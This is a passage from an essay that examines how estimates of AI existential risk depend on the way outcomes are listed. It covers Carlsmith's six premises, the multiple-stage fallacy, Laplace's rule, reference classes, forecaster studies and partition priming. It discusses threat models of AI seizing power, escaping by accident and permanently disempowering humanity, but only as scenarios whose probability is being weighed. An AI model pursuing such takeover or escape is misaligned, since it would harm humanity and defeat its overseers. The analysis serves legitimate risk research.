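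Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all either a number or a range. Nobody knows how many survival stories it contains, because that depends on what AI will be able to do, and people are bad at predicting what new technologies will do. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. The unknown stories may also be connected to the known ones, so that the failure of one changes the chances of another in ways nobody can work out in advance. Grossi therefore thinks we can give a probability of doom only by making some assumption about the catch-all.

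Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, makes a related criticism with an example. In a world with many superhuman AI systems, humanity might survive because any system that tried to take over would face resistance from the others. Cappelen and colleagues count this resistance as oversight. But nobody has to detect or disable anything for it to work, and Dung doubts that people think of it when they estimate the chance of oversight. If they don't, their estimate of doom is too high, even if the definition of oversight includes such a world. Adding a catch-all category doesn't help, because people can't estimate the probability of a set of scenarios when they have no idea what is in it.

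In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues are happy to count these worlds as a fifth survival story, but doubt that the omission matters much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate how likely each one is. Your friend could stay away for a reason you haven't thought of, but that would be surprising.

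The comparison with missing a party is less reassuring than it sounds. People have seen friends miss many parties, so they know the usual reasons and know that their list is nearly complete. Humanity has no such experience with the arrival of extremely powerful AI. The fifth story also makes a large difference, since accepting it halves the probability of doom for a person who gives every layer 50%.

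### Turning the chain round

Doom requires all four layers to fail, so the four failures can also be read as four conditions for doom. A list of n conditions, each with a 50% chance, gives a probability of doom of (1/2)ⁿ. With six conditions that is 1/64, or about 1.6%, and adding more conditions can bring it as close to zero as one likes.

One can just as easily list conditions for survival. Suppose humanity survives only if researchers learn how to align powerful AI, they do so in time, every leading developer uses their method, and nobody steals a system and removes the safeguards. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 1/16 and the chance of doom is 93.75%. The person who makes this list knows no more about AI than the person who got 6.25% from four layers. Their estimates differ because survival requires every condition on this list to hold,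 but only one of the four layers to work.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares lists three conditions for survival: humanity has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent and takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, says these are not his own numbers. He wants to show that a cautious-sounding person can arrive at a high probability of doom as easily as a low one.

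The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report Soares was criticising, objected that the three conditions aren't strictly necessary. For instance, there must be some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare. This is a fair objection to Soares's list and to the four conditions above, but Soares raises the same objection to lists of conditions for doom.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems will seize power against their developers' intentions and permanently disempower humanity. The estimate rests on six premises. Each has a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

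1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power would help them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but look attractive enough to use anyway (40%).
4. Some of these systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
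5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The probabilities of Carlsmith's premises multiply to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises, and in May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

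Carlsmith gives reasons for these numbers. He gives the second premise 80% because planning seems useful for many of the tasks people want AI to do, and leaves 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do those tasks just as well. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because disempowering everyone is a far bigger step than causing a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Someone who disagrees can dispute those reasons, which isn't possible with a 50% that comes from indifference.

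The choice of premises could still have influenced the result. Carlsmith recognises that people may be reluctant to call any premise very likely, in which case adding premises lowers the overall probability. He rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If he had given every premise 50%, the three-premise version would have produced 12.5% and the six-premise version 1.6%. But he deliberately kept his two versions consistent, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. When he tried low and high values for the six premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

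### The multi-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks people shouldn't use this method at all. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, which means listing several stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability, multiplying them, and treating the small result as a discovery about the world.

His main example comes from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had got through four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%, and Trump won the nomination.

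Yudkowsky identifies three errors in such estimates. People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They also overlook routes to the outcome that skip a stage. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump skipped one by winning enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention. Finally, people prefer middling values, so the answer depends heavily on how many probabilities they are asked for.

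Laplace's game between players of unknown skill shows how much the first error can matter. If the stronger player wins three games in four, multiplying six 50% chances gives player A a 1.6% chance of winning six in a row. The correct chance is 8.9%, because each win is evidence that A is the stronger player. After four wins, A's chance of winning the next two is 56% rather than 25%. Silver should have raised the probabilities of his later stages for the same reason. The probabilities of the later stages on the way to an AI catastrophe should also rise if the stages have a common cause, such as governments being bad at dealing with new technology.

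Soares argues that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was influenced by the number of steps in his argument. Being "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps pulls the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, and 5% lies between the 1.6% this gives for six steps and the 12.5% for three. Soares's own probabilities for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then quickly tried the six-premise version and got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that the number of steps still had some effect on his estimate too.

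He also argues that the routes to doom are disjunctive, meaning that any one of several is enough. For example, a dangerous system could escape by accident even if nobody wanted to deploy it, and that catastrophe would not satisfy all of Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith agrees that this makes the estimate a lower bound, but doubts that such cases account for more than half of the risk. He also thinks that some arguments really do have many steps. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thinks the skill is to divide an argument into the steps it actually has and to make any common cause a separate premise.

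That seems right to me as a description of good forecasting, but a person with no evidence can't follow it because they don't know the actual steps.

Others have questioned whether this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that each probability in his estimate already took the earlier stages into account, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a trap. A commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

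In a more recent case, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objected that the blogger had considered the earlier stages when estimating the later ones but hadn't updated enough on them. Harms then showed that multiplying guesses can also produce a high estimate. If humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, and a 99% chance of surviving each year seems reasonable, the chance of doom is 63%. Bentham's Bulldog also estimated a separate 8% chance that people will deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. The five stages don't cover that risk, which is about three times as large as the 2.6% they produced.

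### An upper bound and a lower bound

Dung suggests estimating the probability of doom twice, once from a list of ways to survive and once from a list of ways to be destroyed. Forgetting a way to survive makes the first estimate too high, and forgetting a way to be destroyed makes the second too low, so the two estimates give an upper and a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

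Estimates from ignorance change when the outcomes are listed differently. Putting 50% on each of the two premises in Cappelen and colleagues' original argument gives a lower bound of 25% on the probability of catastrophe, while putting 50% on each of their four layers gives an upper bound of 6.25%. Dung's method depends on having good reasons for the individual probabilities, so that the main remaining source of error is forgetting a story.

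Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their model gives an upper bound, but this holds only if each layer would save humanity. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that a technical plateau would. Even without extremely powerful systems, widespread use of AI could slowly weaken the institutions that people depend on until a shock makes them collapse, much as banks became fragile before the financial crisis. Cappelen and colleagues answer that this wouldn't count as a technical plateau, because AI that can destroy humanity over hundreds of years is too powerful to fit the definition. Their answer keeps the formula valid, but it also makes a technical plateau less likely than it first sounded, so anyone who gave it 50% with superintelligence in mind should reconsider that estimate.

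If the formula allowed for doom even when a layer holds, a person could add a second catch-all for unlisted ways to be destroyed. Giving it a 50% chance in the cases where some layer succeeds would raise the probability of doom from 6.25% to 53.1%. Adding only a catch-all for unlisted ways to survive lowers the probability from 6.25% to 3.125%.

The table below collects these results. All but the last, which I include for comparison, come from treating possibilities equally without weighing evidence about how likely they are. The highest is 240 times the lowest, and someone who knows nothing has no reason to prefer any of them unless some rule favours one list over the others.

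| List of possibilities | How the credences are set | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers, plus four unlisted survival stories | 50% per layer | 0.39% |
| Six conditions for doom | 50% per condition | 1.6% |
| Four layers, plus a catch-all for survival | 50% per layer | 3.125% |
| Four layers | 50% per layer | 6.25% |
| Four layers, oversight split in two (Grossi) | 50% per layer, then equal parts | 9.375% |
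| Four layers, oversight split in three (Grossi) | 50% per layer, then equal parts | 10.4% |
| Three conditions for doom | 50% per condition | 12.5% |
| Four survival stories and doom | Equal shares | 20% |
| AI becomes extremely powerful, then destroys humanity | 50% per premise | 25% |
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | Equal shares | 50% |
| Four layers, plus a catch-all for doom | 50% per layer and for the catch-all | 53.1% |
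| Extinction, permanent disempowerment, neither | Equal shares | 66.7% |
| Four conditions for survival | 50% per condition | 93.75% |
| Carlsmith's six premises, by 2070 | Argued for one by one | about 5%, later over 10% |

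## How much does the estimate change with the past cases chosen for comparison?

Someone who distrusts lists of possible futures can count past cases instead. They collect events that resemble the arrival of powerful AI, find the fraction that ended in catastrophe, and use that fraction as a starting estimate, as an insurer does with house fires. This brings in data, but the person still has to decide which events to collect.

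The set of past cases is called a reference class, and the fraction of them in which the outcome occurred is its base rate. An event belongs to many reference classes. A 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and a different share of each lives to 80. Narrowing the class eventually stops helping, because the narrowest class, people exactly like this person, contains only this person, whose age at death isn't yet known.

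Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability, including Laplace's definition by equally possible cases and the view of probability as degree of belief. Philosophers have usually treated it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. According to Hájek, the versions that escape it constrain probabilities too little to guide decisions. His remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of living to 80 given that one smokes and the chance given that one runs marathons are then different quantities, so they don't conflict. A marathon runner who smokes must still decide which to use when buying life insurance, and Hájek accepts that this practical problem remains.

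Likewise, there may be one sensible answer to "how likely is catastrophe, given that AI is a new technology?" and another to "how likely is catastrophe, given that AI is like a cleverer species?" Anyone who wants a single p(doom) has to choose between the two answers or find a way to combine them.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects base rates from several reference classes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person can. The table gives the results for human extinction within fifty years after superhuman AGI arrives.

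| Past cases | Outcome counted | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals of a more capable species | Another species goes extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | Humans go extinct | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | An incident kills eight billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Humans go extinct | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

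The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. People who worry about AI tend to use the first class. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. People who regard AI as one more technology use the second class, and those who remember many failed predictions of doom use roughly the same one.

The estimate can also vary within a single class of past cases. About half of megafauna (very large animal) species died out soon after humans arrived, as did 67% of megafauna genera (groups of related species). But humans may be an unusual case. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven living species of great ape, so averaging over all eight gives an eighth of the human figure. One can also average over all primates.

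| Who counts as the more capable arrival | Megafauna species lost | Megafauna genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| The average great ape | 6.25% | 17% |
| The average primate | 0.11% | 0.93% |

The estimate can change from 67% to 0.11% depending on whether the comparison includes chimpanzees and lemurs, and whether it counts species or genera. This change doesn't require any disagreement about the fossils.

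The class of threatening inventions has a similar weakness. Freitas-Groff uses a rule that gives an event a chance of 0.5/(n+1) after it has failed to happen in n cases. Seven inventions without a catastrophe give 6.3% and eighty give 0.6%, which is roughly the range in the first table. The estimate therefore depends on whether atomic, hydrogen and neutron bombs count as one invention or three, because splitting a category into its members raises n and makes AI look safer.

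Freitas-Groff's prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The range for the share of humanity's present resources that AGI will control is 5% to 60%. AI catastrophe lies between these two outcomes, since it is broader than extinction, while AI control of resources could in principle leave people better off.

### Laplace's rule

AI also has its own record, which contains no catastrophes. Using the observed frequency as the estimate would give a probability of zero, which a few decades of safety can't justify. Laplace's rule gives a probability above zero.

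Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance p of producing the event, and treat all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, each value of p gets a weight proportional to pˢ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, because that is how probable the record would be if p were the true chance. The probability of success on the next trial is the average of p under those weights:

P = ∫ pˢ⁺¹(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp / ∫ pˢ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s+1)/(n+2)

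Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the answer follows from the standard result that ∫ pᵃ(1−p)ᵇ dp equals a! b!/(a+b+1)!. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If the sun has risen on n mornings out of n, the estimated probability that it will rise tomorrow is (n+1)/(n+2). For AI, a "success" is a catastrophe, and s is zero.

Treating all values of p as equally likely is also an ignorance prior. It applies the principle of indifference to the chance of the event instead of to the event itself.

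### How long is a trial?

Each day's sunrise counts as one trial, but AI's history has no natural division into trials. AI began as a field of research seventy years ago, at a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. How likely is a catastrophe in the next seventy years?

If seventy years is one trial, there has been one trial and no catastrophe, so the answer is 1/3. If a trial is a year, there have been seventy, and the rule gives a 1/72 chance of catastrophe next year. That chance falls a little with each further safe year, and the probability of getting through all seventy is

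71/72 × 72/73 × … × 140/141 = 71/141

which leaves a 49.6% chance of catastrophe. In general, N safe trials give a probability of N/(2N+1) for the next N.

| Length of a trial | Safe trials so far | Chance of catastrophe in the next 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 70 years | 1 | 33.3% |
| 35 years | 2 | 40% |
| 10 years | 7 | 46.7% |
| 1 year | 70 | 49.6% |
| 1 month | 840 | 49.97% |

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who make different forecasts from the same earthquake-free decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and the other as ten, and their forecasts differ because they started from different priors. With AI, using one long trial implies that in 1956 the chance of reaching 2026 without a catastrophe was 1/2. Using yearly trials implies that it was 1/71, so that a catastrophe before now was 98.6% likely. Seventy years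 without one have greatly lowered the yearly-trial estimate, but only to about a half.

Sevilla and Erdil, who wrote for the research group Epoch AI, recommend letting the trials become infinitely short. Let the record cover T years, cut into N trials, and ask about the next t years, which contain Nt/T trials of the same length. In the chain of multiplied chances each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of no catastrophe is

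(N+1) / (N+1+Nt/T)

As N grows, this approaches T/(T+t). The chance of a catastrophe within t years, after T safe ones, therefore approaches

t / (T+t)

The estimate no longer depends on whether time is counted in years or seconds, but it does depend on the number of past catastrophes, which is zero. Sevilla and Erdil's more principled derivation assumes that events arrive at an unknown average rate, and uses a prior on that rate that doesn't depend on the unit of time. After S events in T years, the probability that no more will happen in the next t years is (1+t/T)⁻ˢ. When S is zero, this probability is 1, which means the event can never happen. They call this absurd and add one "virtual success" to the record, which brings back t/(T+t) as the probability of at least one event. Adding half a success instead, as another standard prior does, lowers the answer for the next seventy years from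 50% to 29%.

All these rules also assume that the event will eventually happen, since t/(T+t) approaches 1 as t grows. Suppose a person gives 50% credence to AI being unable to cause a catastrophe, and uses Laplace's rule with yearly trials for the other 50%. Seventy years without a catastrophe are far more likely if catastrophe is impossible, so that credence rises to 98.6%, and the chance of catastrophe in the next seventy years drops to 0.7%. Shorter trials now lower the estimate, from 11% with one seventy-year trial to 0.06% with monthly trials.

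### When does the record start?

The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived t/(T+t) differently, using an argument Gott called "delta t". If something has lasted T years and we see it at a random moment in its lifetime, the fraction of that lifetime already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The thing will end within t years only if that fraction is more than T/(T+t), which has probability 1 − T/(T+t), or t/(T+t). Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The argument gave it a 50% chance of lasting between about 3 and 24 more years, and it fell after 20.

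Here T is the number of years without an AI catastrophe, which depends on the start date chosen. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, considers five possible start dates for serious efforts towards AGI. The table adds the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the origin of our species, and applies the formula to the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100.

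| Start of the record | What happened then | Safe years | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | 4 | 95% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 26 | 74% |
| 1956 | AI research began | 70 | 51% |
| 1945 | Engineers built the first digital computer | 81 | 48% |
| 1650 | Philosophers tried to represent rational thought in symbols | 376 | 16% |
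| 5000 BC | People in early societies automated parts of their work | about 7,000 | 1% |
| 300,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* appeared | 300,000 | 0.02% |

The first and last answers differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, and there are good reasons to distrust both. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the formula when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, as it is with the records of four and seventy-four years. For any invention that is one week old, the formula gives a 98% chance of catastrophe within a year. The last answer relies on 300,000 years of survival, which is good evidence about the risk from volcanoes but almost none about the risk from machines, because machines didn't exist for nearly all of that time.

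The dates in between aren't obviously better. The programs of the 1970s could not have disempowered anyone, so it is odd to give a safe year in 1975 the same weight as a safe year in 2025. One could measure the record in computing power instead of years. If the total computation ever used for AI doubles every two years, the next two years will use as much as all of history so far, and the formula gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in that time. Counting in years from 1956 instead gives 2.8%. Sevilla and Erdil's correction makes estimates in years and seconds agree, but it can't reconcile estimates in years and computations.

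Gott accepted that the argument fails for anyone who arrives at a special moment. A wedding guest shouldn't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, since the guest is there because the marriage is just beginning. Many people now asking about p(doom) are in a similar position, because they started asking when AI began to improve quickly.

Bostrom (2002) raises two further objections in *The Doomsday Argument*. First, Gott ignores everything else we know. A terrorist with a truck full of explosives, planning to destroy Stonehenge tonight, would be foolish to estimate its future from its age. Second, Gott's formula leaves out some of the evidence we get from finding that a thing still exists. If we might have looked before it began or after it ended, finding it there is some evidence that it lasts a long time.

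### What survivors can learn from surviving

The AI record has another defect that choosing different dates cannot fix. Anyone alive to look back on the last seventy years will find no human extinction in them, however dangerous those years were.

If a thousand planets each have a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% and another thousand each have a risk of 5%, about 932 of the safer planets and 28 of the more dangerous ones will still have inhabitants after seventy years. A visitor who lands on a random planet then and finds people there can be fairly sure that it is one of the safer ones. It is less clear what the inhabitants should conclude. On one view, they learn nothing from being alive, since they could not have observed anything else. On another, most inhabitants live on safer planets, so an inhabitant who doesn't know which kind they are on should reason just as the visitor does.

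Laplace's rule counts each safe year as evidence, as the visitor would. Someone who takes the first view has to ignore the safe years and use the prior alone. That prior puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at about 99% if each year is a trial and at 50% if the whole period is a single trial.

The problem is limited to extinction. Failed predictions of human extinction are a poor reference class because nobody would be left to record a correct one. People who had permanently lost control of their future could still notice it, so the lack of any such event since 1956 is ordinary evidence, as are smaller accidents and near misses.

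### Davidson's forecast of AGI

Davidson applied a modified version of Laplace's rule to a different event, the development of AGI. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asked what that person should have believed in 2021.

With yearly trials from 1956 to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson thought this far too high, because the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Anybody who knows how long ambitious research projects take would have given much lower chances. So he replaced the first-year chance of 1/2 with a lower one, 1/N, drawn from reference classes. After n years without AGI, the chance for the next year becomes 1/(N+n). He called the result a semi-informative prior. The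 table shows what each class implies when the record starts in 1956.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| The same class: conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same class: lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.5% |
| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
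| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considered the first class the most informative. It draws on eleven successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years, though a list of successes is a biased sample. The data were best for mathematical conjectures, but Davidson relied on them least because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

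After also trying versions that counted researchers' working years and computing power as trials, he settled on about 8% by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100. The start date matters less with these low first-year chances than it did in the table for catastrophe. With a first-year chance of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the 2036 figure only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure.

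These figures are now out of date. By 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agreed with that forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams. A more demanding question produced a similar shift. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study that asked about AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Even participants sceptical of AI risk gave a median probability of 90% that such AI would be developed by 2100.

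The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison with Davidson's 20%. But his method deliberately left out evidence of how capable AI systems were becoming, and he listed this omission among its weaknesses. That evidence has since mattered much more to AGI forecasts than the choice of reference class.

### Is any past case similar enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no reference class is good enough to support a probability of extinction from AI. They place events on a spectrum by how well past cases predict them. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate for car accidents might vary by 20% with the data used, which is tolerable. Political events such as a country leaving the eurozone are harder to estimate, since one can count them as failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Extinction from AI is much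 harder still. Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, because none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They contrast this with asteroids, which have never ended civilisation either. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory links minor AI accidents to the loss of human control.

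Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record in other fields doesn't show that their estimates of extinction risk are reliable. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1%. By one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this person does worse than someone who reports the true figures. A forecaster could therefore habitually exaggerate tiny risks without it showing in their record. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they don't want governments to restrict people's freedom based on these estimates.

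Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities are useful even for events without a clear reference class, because they help people reason about such events and say more precisely what they expect. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but that is a principle about justifying laws, and a person could accept it while thinking that catastrophe is quite likely.

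Freitas-Groff defends reference classes against the charge that they lead only to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing its favourite class. The defence is that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of answers can indicate a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. The last point is the most convincing. The range depends on which classes are included. Freitas-Groff concludes that most reference classes don't support a better-than-even chance of doom, but the list doesn't include Laplace's rule applied to AI's own record, which gives 51% by 2100 if the record starts in 1956 and 95% if it starts in 2022.

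### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

In a study by Rosenberg and colleagues, two groups of well-informed people started from different comparisons. The study had 22 participants and ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the eleven sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, referred by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by the wider effective altruism community. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

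The forecasts were for an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than AI catastrophe, since it would exclude billions of people living permanently under the control of AI. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% at the beginning to 0.12% at the end, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining gap, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well.

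Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the gap to different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Neither group used t/(T+t), but the formula gives a rough idea of how much they differed. For the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, it yields 0.12% if the safe record is about 64,000 years long, and 20% if it is about 300. The sceptics in effect treated the coming decades as a normal part of human prehistory and history, while the concerned group thought most of that past was no longer relevant.

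The groups' estimates were much closer for the long run. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. They also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Much of the groups' disagreement about this century was therefore about how soon AI will become that powerful.

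## Do estimates of AI risk depend on the options people are shown?

The sceptics and the concerned forecasters chose their own comparisons, but people answering a survey have less freedom because its writers decide how many outcomes to list. Psychologists have found that people's probability estimates shift towards an equal share for each listed outcome, even when they know something about the subject. Most of these experiments are about weather, sport and share prices. Surveys about AI weren't designed to measure this effect, but some of their results are hard to explain without it.

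### Two ways to ask about Sunday

If someone asks how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week, there seem to be two possibilities (it will be or it won't), and splitting the probability equally gives each 1/2. If they ask how likely next week's hottest day is to be Sunday, the event is the same, but there seem to be seven possibilities, and an equal split gives each 1/7. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) gave people one wording or the other and found that their answers leaned towards the equal split for that wording. Among undergraduates at the University of Chicago, the median answer was 30% for the first wording and 15% for the second.

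In that study, 94 people answered the Sunday question and two similar ones, about a lacrosse title and a share price. When the wording suggested a long list of outcomes, 49% of the answers matched an equal share of that list, compared with 19% when the wording suggested only two outcomes.

Fox and Rottenstreich also tested whether the seven-day wording makes any event sound less likely. They asked another 42 people whether the hottest day would fall on a weekday, which has an equal share of 5/7 with the seven-day wording and 1/2 with the yes-or-no wording. This time the mean answer was higher with the seven-day wording, at 72% compared with 61%.

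The effect also appeared when people had some evidence. In another study, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and estimated the chance that the applicant would get an offer. The median was 40% when the question suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a field of competing applicants.

### What happened when others repeated the studies

These samples were small. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies in 2024 with 603 Americans recruited online. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table compares the results, with effect sizes given as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations. Ding and Feldman had to reconstruct the original effect sizes from the published statistics, which gave them a single figure for the first three questions.

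| Event | Equal share under each wording | Median answers in 2024 | Effect size in 2003 | Effect size in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 24% or 15% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| A named team wins the lacrosse scoring title | 50% or 14% | 20% or 15% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| A named share rises more than 29 others | 50% or 3% | 10% or 5% | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 60% or 71% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
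| The applicant gets the job | 50% or 10% | 70% or 50% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The medians all differ in the expected direction, but the effects are smaller than in 2003. The difference was statistically significant on one of two tests for the lacrosse question and on neither for the share price. Among people who answered the share question first, the difference was significant on one of the tests, so answering other questions beforehand may have weakened the effect.

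Fox and Rottenstreich also tested whether the wording changes what people choose. They offered 144 people either a sure payment or a gamble on one share beating the rest of the Dow Jones index. When the wording suggested two outcomes, 23% chose the gamble, compared with 11% when it suggested thirty. Ding and Feldman found no such effect. In their version, 21% preferred the gamble under the two-outcome wording and 24% under the thirty-outcome wording.

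The failure might be due to payment, since the original participants had a chance of being paid and the new ones made hypothetical choices. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, recommends the replication and includes its reviewers' comments. One reviewer thought the result pointed to a difference between stating a probability and making a choice. If so, a survey's format could change the p(doom) that people report without changing what they would do about AI.

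The wording also affects people's answers less than the theory might suggest. When Ding and Feldman asked the Sunday question in its yes-or-no form, 19% of participants answered within five percentage points of 1/2, but 34% answered within five points of 1/7. Many people evidently thought of the seven days for themselves. That is harder to do for AI catastrophe, which has no standard list of alternatives, so respondents may rely more on the list they see.

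### Experts and equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, looked at lists of outcomes that people can see in full. They think a typical person starts by giving every listed outcome the same probability, then adjusts for what they know, but not by enough.

*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes a test of members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession includes helping others estimate probabilities. The members estimated how large their society would be in five years. Half saw five ranges with only the last above 1,000, and the other half saw five ranges with the last four above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

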